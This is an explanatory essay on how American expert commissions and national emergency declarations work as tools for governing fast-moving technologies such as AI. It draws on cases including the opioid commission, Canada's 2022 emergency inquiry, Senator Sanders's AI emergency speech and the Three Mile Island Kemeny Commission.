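# Expert commissions as an emergency tool for fast-moving technologies

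## What is an expert commission, and why appoint one in an emergency?

An expert commission is a temporary body that a government or legislature creates to investigate a question or give advice, and that dissolves when its work is done. Most of its members come from outside the agency responsible for the subject. The United States has appointed such bodies after terrorist attacks, a financial crisis and the loss of two space shuttles. Congress has also created them when nothing had yet gone badly wrong, including one on artificial intelligence in 2018 and one on emerging biotechnology in 2021.

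Governments can struggle to keep up with technologies that change quickly. Agencies build up knowledge slowly, through staff they hired years ago and rules they wrote for older products, and legislators have many other subjects to follow. A new capability or an unexpected accident can raise a risk within months. An official must then decide soon whether to restrict the technology, test it further or leave it alone, but many of the people who understand it work for the companies that sell it. A commission is one way to get their knowledge, and that of their critics, to that official. A national emergency declaration, by which a president unlocks powers held in other statutes, gives the official more authority but doesn't supply this knowledge.

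### Forms and powers

Who created a body and who receives its report are better guides to what it is than its name. Some American bodies with "commission" in their titles are permanent regulators, while some temporary commissions are called a "board", "panel" or "task force".

The president creates a presidential commission by executive order, a written directive, and the commission reports to the president. Congress creates a congressional commission by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines one as a body that Congress establishes for a limited time, that reports to Congress, and whose members are chosen at least partly by members of Congress. A standing board is permanent, so it already has members and procedures when an incident occurs. An agency task force is a group of officials with a question and a deadline. Outside the United States,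 the nearest equivalent is often a public inquiry, which a government or parliament sets up, usually after a disaster or scandal.

| Form | Who creates it | Who sits on it | Can it compel evidence? | How fast can it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential commission | The president, by executive order | People the president chooses, mostly outsiders | Normally only if Congress grants the power | Once the president has named members and filed a charter |
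| Congressional commission | Congress, by statute | Appointees of congressional leaders and sometimes of the president | Rarely | Six months or more may pass after enactment |
| Standing board | Congress, the president or an agency | Outside experts, sometimes with officials | Depends on its statute | In about a week, if it has members and a current charter |
| Agency task force | An agency head or the president | Government officials only | Only through powers its agencies already hold | At once |
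| Public inquiry | A government or parliament | Judges, academics or legislators | Depends on national law | Varies widely |

The power to compel evidence usually takes the form of a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Straus (2022), in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, catalogued 168 congressional commissions from 1989 to 2020, of which only 12 could issue subpoenas. Legislators worry that private citizens, who don't answer to voters, might misuse the power, or that one party might use it against the other. When they do grant it, they often limit it. The commission that studied gambling in the 1990s could demand documents but not testimony, and the one that investigated the 2008 financial crisis needed the agreement of at least one minority-party appointee to issue a subpoena. Congress much more often gives a commission the right to request information from federal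 agencies, usually with no means of enforcing the request. That right would do little for a commission whose evidence is held by a private company.

Start-up time varies just as much. Congress has allowed between 15 days and 18 months for appointing members. Straus warns that appointments, hiring and finding offices may together take half a year after a bill becomes law. If a technology changes every few months, a congressional commission on that timetable would hold its first serious discussion after the situation had already changed.

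### How common they are

Commissions are a routine tool of American government. The Congressional Research Service counted 174 congressional commissions between 1989 and 2025, nearly five a year, including some set up to plan anniversaries. The pace has dropped, from 21 created in 1999 and 2000 to two in 2023 and 2024.

The count is far larger if it includes every committee that advises the executive branch. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, found 1,021 in the 2023 fiscal year. Statutes required 58 percent of them, and presidential directives required only 3 percent, or about 30. Most of the 1,021 committees have little to do with emergencies. Many review applications for research grants, and others advise on narrow subjects such as the marketing of table grapes.

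That stock has since shrunk. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to cut advisory committees that the law did not require. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the aims as improving accountability, reducing waste and promoting innovation. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reports that about 160 committees closed in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, against a yearly average of 39 since 1997. The administration had created six new ones, compared with the usual 47. The Department of Homeland Security had also left about a dozen boards without any members. A government that dismantles its standing boards has fewer experts on call in an emergency and is more likely to have to set up a commission from scratch.

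### Finding facts and giving advice

Fact-finding commissions establish what happened and why, while advisory commissions recommend what the government should do next, whether or not there has been an accident. Many commissions do both. Congress asked the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 to report on their facts and causes and to propose measures that would prevent further attacks.

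Fact-finding and advice place different demands on a commission. Fact-finding depends on getting evidence from people who may not want to share it, so subpoenas and investigators matter. The findings stay useful even if nobody acts on them for years. Advice depends more on judgment about things that have not happened yet, and it goes out of date quickly. If a new technology has not yet caused a disaster, a commission has to reason from tests, near misses and specialists' disputed forecasts. In an emergency, officials also want the advice before anyone has finished establishing the facts.

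Neither kind of commission can order anyone to act on its conclusions. American law reserves the decision to the president or another federal officer, and the Congressional Research Service notes that in most cases Congress need not even respond to a commission's report. As McDowall writes in *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, "Commissions rely on persuasion." The apparent exception is the closing of military bases. In five rounds, Congress had a commission draw up the list of bases to close and committed in advance to consider that list under accelerated procedures. Members could then accept closures that each of them would have fought individually. But the commission's influence still came from Congress's commitment, and Congress would have to make a similar one for any technology commission whose advice it wanted to be hard to ignore.

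### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after a House inquiry found that advisory groups were multiplying without a common policy. The Senate committee behind the bill also feared that private interests could influence officials through groups that met out of public view. The Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), covers most groups that a president or agency sets up or effectively controls to get collective advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government.

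A committee that falls under the Act may not meet or take any action until officials have filed its charter, a short document that sets out its objectives, duties, cost, expected number of meetings and lifespan. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. Meetings are open to the public unless officials give written reasons for closing them. Protecting trade secrets is a permitted reason, which would matter for any panel that examined a company's unreleased product. The public may read the committee's papers and minutes. A federal officer must attend every meeting and can adjourn it. The committee expires after two years unless someone renews it or a statute provides otherwise. When a presidential committee publishes a report, the president has a year, which is a long time in an emergency, to tell Congress what the government will do about each recommendation or why it will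 do nothing. This requirement does not apply to other committees.

The waiting periods themselves are short. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), an agency that wants a new committee on its own authority must consult the General Services Administration, which oversees the system, and explain in writing why the committee is essential and why no existing source could give the same advice. It must publish that explanation at least seven days before filing the charter and announce each meeting at least seven days ahead. The two waits total two weeks if they run one after the other, and officials can shorten both in exceptional circumstances. The General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) cut the notice period for meetings from 15 days in December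 2025. A president who creates a commission by executive order skips the written justification and the notice before filing.

A committee can also do much of its work between public meetings. Members may gather and analyze information in private as long as they do not deliberate, and subcommittees may meet without notice if the full committee properly debates the subcommittees' work. The slower steps are finding experts who are available, checking their financial interests and hiring staff.

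Officials who need advice quickly also have lawful ways around the Act. It does not apply to task forces made up entirely of federal employees, to the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, or to groups that the Director of National Intelligence exempts on security grounds. Congress can also exempt a commission in the statute that creates it. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences follow separate rules, which require the academy to name its appointees publicly and keep the committee free of agency control. An official may also consult several specialists right away and ask each for a personal opinion, because the Act covers only groups that advise collectively.

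Ignoring the Act is riskier. In April 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five outside researchers to review climate science, without a charter, public meetings or any announcement. Their report appeared within months and disputed the view that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Two advocacy groups sued, and in January 2026 a court ruled in their favor, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. Emails the department released during the case showed that its own reviewers had called parts of the report misleading before publication. In March 2026 another federal judge temporarily blocked the health secretary's new appointments to the government's main vaccine panel because they probably broke the balance requirement. Skipping the procedure saves a few weeks but gives opponents a way to discredit the advice.

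### Why governments appoint them

Governments usually cite expertise as their main reason for appointing a commission. Legislators and their staff seldom have deep knowledge of a technical field, and a commission can work on one subject full time. It can also take up a problem that falls under several congressional committees, as most new technologies do. Its members can negotiate away from daily party politics, and since few of them face re-election, they can propose sensible but unpopular measures. If people from both parties sign the same report, members of Congress can vote the same way at less political risk. A panel of well-known figures also draws attention to a subject the press might otherwise ignore.

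A committee's independence is the claim that most needs checking, because the people who appoint a committee keep considerable control over it. Unless a statute or directive provides otherwise, they can remove its members at any time. Some members represent an industry, a union or a campaign group and are expected to argue its side. Government ethics rules do not treat these representatives as public employees, so agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest. Including them may be a fair way to hear from an industry, but a panel with many of them is closer to a negotiation than to a scientific assessment.

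Critics most often accuse politicians of appointing commissions to avoid blame. A politician who appoints one gets credit for taking a problem seriously without taking a position on it, and can later embrace the report if it is popular or attribute it to the commission if it isn't. Critics also say that commissions help governments delay, since a government can respond to every demand for action by pointing to a report that is still being written. Some commissions have had three years or more to finish. Other complaints are that appointees are not accountable to voters, that seats can serve as rewards for political friends, and that governments sometimes spend more than $10 million on recommendations nobody has to follow. Kush Desai, a spokesman for the Trump White House, made a related complaint about emergencies, arguing that during the COVID-19 pandemic the government's many advisory committees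 "did little to meaningfully inform policymaking".

A government can have both noble and cynical motives for appointing a commission. Nobody can read those motives directly from an executive order, but the commission's terms offer some evidence of them. A government that wants an answer has reason to ask a narrow question, set a near deadline and name the official who will act on the reply. One that mainly wants the subject to go away does better with a broad question and a distant deadline.

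The record of official inquiries gives the cynics some support. *September 11 and postcrisis investigation* (2010), a chapter in *Governing after Crisis*, a collection on the politics of investigation, describes such inquiries as an almost "Pavlovian" response to crises in Western democracies. Its examples range from Pearl Harbor and the assassination of President Kennedy to the Brixton riots in London and the Madrid bombings of 2004. According to the chapter, most such inquiries lead to little reform. However, the foreign policy scholar Jordan Tama found that American national security commissions did best when the executive branch created them in response to a crisis.

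## What does declaring a national emergency add to expert advice?

Declaring a national emergency lets a president act on what an expert commission can only recommend, but only with powers that Congress wrote into other laws, often decades earlier and for other kinds of problems. How much a declaration helps with a new technology depends on what those laws allow.

### How a declaration works

Until the 1970s, American national emergencies tended to stay in force after their causes had passed. A Senate committee began studying the only one it knew of, which President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism", and found that four were still in force, including one from a 1970 postal strike. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on old declarations and set a procedure for new ones.

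Under the National Emergencies Act, now in the U.S. Code's title *War and National Defense*, the president declares the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president has wide freedom to decide what counts as one.

The president must then name the provisions of law that he or his officials intend to use. Until he does, nobody may use any emergency power. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush listed nine sections of military and coast guard law, including the one for calling up reservists. A president can add provisions later by executive order. This requirement gives officials good reason to ask any panel that requests a declaration which provisions it wants and what the government would do with them.

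The president must report to Congress on what the government spends under the emergency in each six-month period. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before. Presidents have renewed the 2001 emergency every year, but a 2020 declaration about foreign equipment in the electricity grid seems to have lapsed. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute that keeps a list of declarations, found no notice renewing or ending it.

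The president can also end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by passing a law. Ending one is much harder for Congress than the Act's drafters intended. As first enacted, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-412* (1976) let the two houses end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down such congressional vetoes, and two years later Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him.

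According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies by February 2025. Only one had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 after three years. The Act itself also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency. A Senate committee held such reviews in 1980, over Iran, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another until a House resolution in the 2005–2006 Congress.

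Emergencies have accumulated as a result. The Brennan Center counted 91 declarations between 1976 and June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan said during a Supreme Court argument that "there are 43 national emergencies now," a remark quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*. A declaration may once have told the public that something exceptional was happening, but with more than 40 in force, it is now a weak signal.

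### Which powers matter for technology

The law presidents cite most often is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. After declaring an emergency over such a threat, the president can block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and can freeze their property. Most economic sanctions rest on the act. Congress has exempted some things, including personal communications and "informational materials" such as films and publications, which later mattered for software.

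The Supreme Court narrowed this law on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had declared an emergency over the trade deficit and used the Act to put tariffs on goods from most countries. A lawyer for five of the businesses that sued argued in The Dispatch that trade deficits were neither an emergency nor unusual, and hardly a threat. The Court decided the case on a different point, holding by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of those six justices added that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim a power of such economic weight.

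Trump ended the tariffs that day but renewed the underlying trade emergency in March, so the declaration survived without the power he had made it to use. Sanctions and bans on foreign transactions are as secure as before, because the Act mentions them expressly. A president who claimed a new power under the Act's general wording, for instance over AI companies, would now have a weaker case.

On a smaller scale, the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency without waiting for the president. The declaration lasts 90 days and can be renewed. It allows the department to make grants quickly, waive some reporting deadlines and draw on an emergency fund, if Congress has put money in it. Some other powers also require the president to declare a national emergency. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the secretary declared a public health emergency on January 31,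 2020, and the president declared a national emergency on March 13. Only then could the department relax the rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans, so that hospitals could treat more patients.

The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without declaring a national emergency. The Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and use loans and purchase commitments to expand production. It also lets the government demand information from businesses. A declaration loosens some conditions on the loans and purchase commitments. President Trump made five determinations under the Act on April 20, 2026, which the Brennan Center lists as extensions of the energy emergency he had declared in January 2025.

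President Biden used this last power in October 2023 to make companies that trained the largest AI models report on their training runs, security and safety test results. *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, an opinion article in The Hill, called this an abuse of a wartime law that Congress had passed to prevent shortages. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on this use of the law.

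The reporting power may be the most valuable of these to an expert panel, because few commissions can compel a company to hand over anything. Officials could collect the companies' test results themselves and, within the Act's confidentiality rules, show them to the panel. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) describes one camp in the AI debate as wanting extensive testing of models before their general release. Officials could use the reporting power to get the results of such tests, but not to keep a model off the market. That would probably require a new law.

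### What presidents have done with declarations on technology

On May 15, 2019, President Trump declared an emergency over telecommunications equipment and services from "foreign adversaries", a term that the government later applied to China and Russia, among others. The order, which relied on the economic powers act, authorized the commerce secretary to ban transactions in foreign-made technology that posed an undue risk of sabotage or spying.

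The legal power existed from that day, but officials were slow to use it. The Commerce Department published working rules only in January 2021, 20 months later. It announced its first outright ban under them, on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, in June 2024. Trump renewed the emergency in May 2026.

In August 2020 Trump extended the same emergency to two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat, and tried to ban dealings with them. Federal judges blocked both bans within weeks. In the TikTok case the judge relied largely on the exception for informational materials, since users of the app exchange videos, pictures and news. The WeChat judge cited users' freedom of speech. President Biden withdrew both orders in 2021. An emergency order restricting an AI system could meet the same objections, because much of what such systems produce is text and images.

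In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. He had already received plenty of advice, and the concern was widely shared in both parties. The hard part was deciding which investments to ban. The Treasury held two rounds of public comment before issuing final rules in October 2024. For general-purpose AI, it banned investment in systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it set a lower limit for systems trained mainly on biological data. The rules took effect in January 2025, almost 17 months after the declaration. Trump renewed the emergency that August, and in December 2025 Congress put a similar program into ordinary law.

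Neither declaration sped up regulation much. The president could sign one in an afternoon, but his officials then needed a year or more to turn phrases such as "undue risk" into rules that a company could follow. Outside experts could have shortened this technical work if they had started before the declaration.

In every case, the emergency powers were also aimed abroad, at foreign suppliers, foreign-owned apps or American money going overseas. A 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, which Trump renewed in March 2026, targets the property of hackers and their backers, most of them overseas. None of these declarations gave the government control over what an American company may build at home with American money.

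### The opioid commission

The opioid crisis is the clearest American case of a commission followed by an emergency declaration. On March 29, 2017, President Trump created the President's Commission on Combating Drug Addiction and the Opioid Crisis. Governor Chris Christie of New Jersey led it, and the other original members were two governors, a former congressman who had campaigned for mental health care, and a Harvard scientist who studied addiction.

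Under the order, an interim report was due within 90 days. The commission delivered it on July 31, about a month late but only six weeks after its first public meeting in mid-June. Its "first and most urgent" request was that the president declare a national emergency under either the Public Health Service Act or the Stafford Act, the law that funds disaster relief. About 142 Americans were dying of drug overdoses each day. The members hoped that a declaration would free the cabinet to act and push Congress to provide money.

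Most of the other requests were more specific. The commission wanted the government to let Medicaid pay for treatment in larger residential centers, which an old rule prevented. It asked for more training for doctors who prescribe opioids and for wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. It also wanted states to share their prescription records.

On August 10 Trump told reporters that the crisis was a national emergency, but he did not sign a declaration. On October 26 he had the acting health secretary declare a public health emergency instead. Officials thought the Stafford Act, with its fund for hurricanes and floods, was a poor fit for a long-running epidemic. The narrower declaration brought almost no money because the public health emergency fund held about $57,000.

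In September 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the opioid emergency declaration had made 17 powers available and that the government had used three. One let the health department survey doctors who prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction, without the usual paperwork clearance. Another let it skip a public notice period for Medicaid projects in two states. The third sped up support for research. Officials told the auditors that many of the other powers were designed for outbreaks of infectious disease or natural disasters and did not fit the opioid crisis.

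Meanwhile, the commission's specific requests moved forward by ordinary means. On November 1, 2017, the day the commission published its final report, the health department used a power it already had to invite states to apply for permission to spend Medicaid money in larger treatment centers. In October 2018, Congress passed a law that further loosened the restriction on this funding.

The declaration kept the subject in the news, and members of Congress who wanted money for treatment could cite it. But nobody can separate that effect from the publicity that 70,000 overdose deaths in 2017 were already generating. The commission asked for an emergency declaration in general terms before anyone had checked which of its proposals emergency powers would help carry out. If the interim report had listed them, the government might have seen in July that it needed a Medicaid waiver and an appropriation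 more than a declaration.

### An inquiry after every emergency

In the opioid case, expert advice came before the declaration. In Canada, the Emergencies Act of 1988 requires an inquiry afterwards, which the government must open within 60 days of the end of any emergency it declares under the Act. The inquiry must cover the circumstances that led to the declaration and the measures the government took, and its report must reach Parliament within 360 days. Parliament also votes early on whether to confirm the emergency.

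No government used the Act until February 14, 2022. By then, truck drivers and their supporters had occupied the center of Ottawa for more than two weeks to protest COVID-19 rules, and protesters had blocked several border crossings. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's cabinet declared a public order emergency, banned certain gatherings and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. It revoked the declaration nine days later.

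In April the government appointed Paul Rouleau, an appeal court judge from Ontario, to lead the inquiry. He held six weeks of public hearings that autumn, heard more than 70 witnesses, including Trudeau, and saw cabinet papers that governments normally keep secret. He did not see the legal advice ministers had relied on, because the government refused to release it.

Rouleau reported in February 2023, just inside the deadline. He found that the police and the three levels of government had mishandled the protests, and that a better response from them would probably have made the emergency unnecessary. He concluded, with evident reluctance, that the cabinet had met the Act's high threshold, though he said reasonable people could disagree.

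In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that parts of the emergency measures violated constitutional rights. He admitted that he might have supported the decision if he had been in cabinet at the time. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026.

The disagreement between judge and commissioner undermines the Canadian rule less than it may seem to. Rouleau had no power to annul anything, and it was not the courts' job to ask why the police had failed. The rule guaranteed a full record within a year, whoever held power, and ministers knew this when they made their decision. American law requires no such inquiry. After a national emergency ends, the president must give Congress a final account of spending, but any wider inquiry depends on politicians who may have reasons to avoid one. For fast-moving technologies,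 however, a compulsory inquiry's findings come too late for the emergency in question.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cost-of-living Emergency Act* (2026), a bill Representative Chris Deluzio introduced in March, would make a commission part of a national emergency. It does not concern technology, but its design could be copied. Congress itself would declare the emergency, which would end after 180 days unless both houses and the president agreed to extend it, reversing the usual presumption that emergencies continue. A commission of eight legislators and four outside experts would have to be in place within 14 days, with power to summon witnesses. At least 30 days before the emergency expired, the commission would vote on which of the emergency measures should continue. The bill's weakness is that legislators would outnumber the outside experts two to one. It did not get past its committees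 in its first months.

### Sanders's declaration on AI

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that AI was a national emergency that required "immediate and bold action from Congress". He cited warnings from AI researchers and company leaders that people could lose control of the technology, and described recent failures in banking, air travel and email as a possible sign of worse to come. He said that some people would call him an alarmist, but that he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

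Sanders's speech had no legal effect because a single senator cannot declare a national emergency. Only the president can do so under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders cited no statute and activated no statutory powers, and the Senate did not vote. Congress could declare an emergency by passing a law, as Deluzio's bill would.

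A declaration by the president wouldn't have given Sanders what he wants either. His bill would permanently ban AI that far exceeds human abilities and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to his office's release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The economic powers act requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction, so it is a poor fit for a pause on American laboratories, even though many of them have foreign investors and customers. The Public Health Service Act would matter if an AI system helped somebody cause an epidemic. The president could use the Defense Production Act to collect information and possibly to direct computing power toward safety work, but the law is meant to get companies to produce things.

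Sanders seems to have understood this, since he addressed his demands to Congress. His bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reported that he would reintroduce it in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses. The speech is easier to judge as a bid for attention, which commissions also make, than as a legal act.

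### Declaring an emergency before it happens

Sanders asked for action before a catastrophe. The main objection to this had appeared in October in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, which Frazier (2026) wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Frazier warned that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

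The history of the National Emergencies Act supports this worry. A president can easily declare an emergency and renew it with a single notice, and Congress has almost never managed to end one. An emergency based on a forecast is even harder to end because no event marks when it is over, and officials could say in any year that the feared disaster had not happened yet. Presidents also tend to find new uses for their powers, as the tariffs showed.

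Some scholars would rather restrict emergency powers than avoid them. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos defended using these powers for a wider range of modern crises, within a framework they described as restrictive and non-partisan. They were replying to *Unlawful Actions for Good*, in which Schmidt and Kimbrell accused them of excusing unlawful acts done for a good purpose. The critics have the stronger point when the crisis is still a prediction, because limits on purpose work best when outsiders can check whether the purpose is real, and nobody can yet check whether a forecast is right.

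The argument for acting early is still strong. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing advanced AI under uncertainty, is based on the premise that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee such systems, and so cannot wait until the systems exist. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the federal government prepare for AI emergencies as it does for terrorism and pandemics, whose exact form and date are also unknown to planners. One of their three scenarios is a loss of control over a powerful system. An April 2026 opinion article in The Progressive pointed out that California's and New York's AI laws provide for routine oversight but contain no plan for a crisis.

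These are all reasons to prepare early, which takes staff, information and agreed procedures. Congress can fund these by ordinary law, and a commission can help design them without suspending anyone's rights. A panel could also list in advance, for each plausible kind of accident, which existing powers would apply, which official holds them and where the law provides none. The opioid commission left this work undone. With such a list, a president could sign a useful declaration on the first day of an emergency, and Congress would know which gaps to fill before then.

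The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would limit the damage from a mistaken declaration of an AI emergency by ending any national emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. According to Schmidt's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, committees in both houses approved the bill in December 2024 with a single vote against, but nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress. Thirty days is too short for a new commission to investigate an accident, but experts who have already prepared may be able to tell legislators in that time whether the danger is real.

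## What did the commissions on Three Mile Island, Challenger and Deepwater Horizon change?

The best evidence of what an expert commission can do about a dangerous technology comes from commissions appointed after accidents. Presidents appointed them after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and gave each six months or less. Enough time has passed to see what happened to their advice. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigating board also checked whether the agency's reforms after Challenger had lasted.

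Such commissions can easily get too much credit, because a serious accident frightens regulators and companies into making changes immediately, and some of those changes were under consideration before the accident.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, a pump stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve the rising pressure, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. But the valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators didn't know, because a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. A gauge also led them to think the system held too much water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor's core melted, but the containment building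 kept most of the radiation in.

Two weeks later President Carter signed *Executive Order 12130* (1979), which created a commission of up to 12 people from outside the executive branch. They had six months from their first meeting to explain the accident and assess the utility company, the emergency response and the public's access to information. They also had to examine how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the permanent federal regulator, had licensed and inspected the plant.

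Carter chose John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, as chairman. The other members included the governor of Arizona, the honorary chairman of Texas Instruments, a union president, a sociologist, a physician and Anne Trunk, who lived in Middletown. Only one, Thomas Pigford, was a professor of nuclear engineering. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, reports that the White House kept out people with strong views for or against nuclear power, but Kemeny remembered his colleagues' views as ranging from strongly for to strongly against. *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979), a talk Kemeny gave at Dartmouth days after finishing the job, describes how little he knew at the start. He and his wife had tried to work out what "N.R.C." stood for on their way to the White House to accept the job.

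Carter's order let the commission ask federal agencies for information, but the commission could not compel companies to provide it. Congress granted that power in *Public Law 96-12* (1979), which passed both houses within a week. Carter signed it on May 23, six weeks after his order. The commission could now summon witnesses, question them under oath, demand documents and inspect the plant, and federal courts could punish anyone who refused. Its staff grew to more than 60, many of them from agencies such as NASA and the Justice Department. According to *Commission Operations and Methodology*, an appendix to its report, the commission held 12 days of public hearings and took more than 150 depositions.

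The subpoenas gave Kemeny's commission evidence that the company probably would not have volunteered. His chief counsel asked him to sign one for every paper a company held on the reactor, and guessed that it would bring in 100,000 pages. Kemeny told him he was out of his mind, but signed it. In one company's files, the lawyers found a document that led them to an earlier near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had turned off the emergency water in 1977 because the same kind of gauge misled them. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer named Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the steam systems for both plants, warned his colleagues in a memorandum that this mistake could badly damage a core at full power. Two managers eventually discussed the warning at a coffee machine. One said he had told the other that Dunn was right, but the other remembered hearing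 that everything was fine, so nobody sent operators new instructions until two weeks after the accident.

Early accounts of the Three Mile Island accident blamed the operators. When the operators testified that nobody had prepared them for anything like it, John Kemeny, who chaired the commission, at first didn't believe them. His staff then found that the simulator used for training could not reproduce the accident, and the investigation shifted its focus from equipment to people.

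The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported on October 30, 1979. Its main conclusion was that preventing another such accident would take fundamental changes in organization, procedures and above all attitudes, at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and probably throughout the industry. Engineers had spent years studying the sudden rupture of a huge pipe, which automatic equipment would have to handle, and had neglected smaller, slower failures that people would have to handle. Operators could fail the safety systems part of the licensing exam and still pass overall. An inspector had checked the reactor a few months before the accident without looking at any equipment. John Kemeny, who chaired the President's Commission, said it never found out who ran the NRC, whose five commissioners had equal authority.

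The members reached these conclusions without knowing how badly the core was damaged. Nobody saw inside it until July 1982, when engineers lowered a small camera and found a large void and a pile of rubble. The discovery did little harm to the report, because its main findings concerned why people had let a small failure grow into a large one.

The Kemeny Commission's report on Three Mile Island contained 44 recommendations, 36 of them unanimous. They called for better training, modern control rooms, realistic emergency plans, and for any new plants to be built far from cities. The boldest was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator and have a permanent outside committee monitor both the agency and the industry. Kemeny told Congress that the members would not have voted for either the administrator or the committee without the other.

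The Three Mile Island commissioners could not agree on whether to halt new construction permits. Under a rule they had adopted unanimously, a recommendation needed seven of the 12 votes. A halt until the president and Congress had considered the report got six votes, as did a halt tied to a new policy on where to build plants. A flat two-year halt got four. Eight members, including the chairman, John Kemeny, voted for at least one version. Kemeny did not vote for the version tied to siting because it would have let the existing Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide when the halt was over, and he had no confidence in that agency. He told Congress that the members found it easy to say how a moratorium should start but could not agree on how to end one.

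They did agree unanimously on a weaker text. According to *Commission Recommendations*, before issuing any new license the NRC should assess, case by case, the need for new safety improvements and the competence of the utility, and should require approved state and local emergency plans. At a joint hearing on October 31, whose transcript Congress published as *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), one member, Theodore Taylor, called this a very strong moratorium. Harry McPherson replied that some absent colleagues did not think they had voted for one. Patrick Haggerty, who had drafted the text, said he had voted for none of the moratorium proposals. The members had agreed on wording that each could interpret differently, which gave little guidance to the officials who had to act on it.

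The consumer advocate Ralph Nader argued in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI* that the commission's criticisms repeated what informed people had been admitting for a decade, and that only a clear call for a moratorium would have given them force. He blamed Kemeny for failing to broker a compromise among the members who wanted some kind of halt. He also objected to the commission's sharp line between human and technical failure, since some machines place an unrealistic burden on the people who run them. He noted that the commission had said nothing about protecting whistleblowers or paying for citizens to take part in licensing.

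The charge about Kemeny's leadership rests on unnamed sources, and the commission had partly answered the point about machines by criticizing the control room, where hundreds of lights flashed at once. Nader's best evidence was the members' own warning in the report that improvements would fail if unchanged organizations carried them out with the same attitudes. But the members left the pace of licensing to the NRC. Kemeny argued that they had studied one accident, not the country's energy choices, and that the decision belonged to the president and Congress.

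Carter replied on December 7, less than six weeks after he received the report. His staff had endorsed 38 of the 44 recommendations. In *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report* (1979), he promised to give the NRC's chairman more power rather than replace the commission with a single administrator. His advisers feared that a single administrator would make safety decisions more political, and they saw no support for the idea among key members of Congress. Carter also replaced the chairman and put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of emergency planning outside the plants. He ruled out a long moratorium, citing the country's dependence on foreign oil. The NRC had already decided to pause licensing while it made reforms, and he asked it to finish them within six months.

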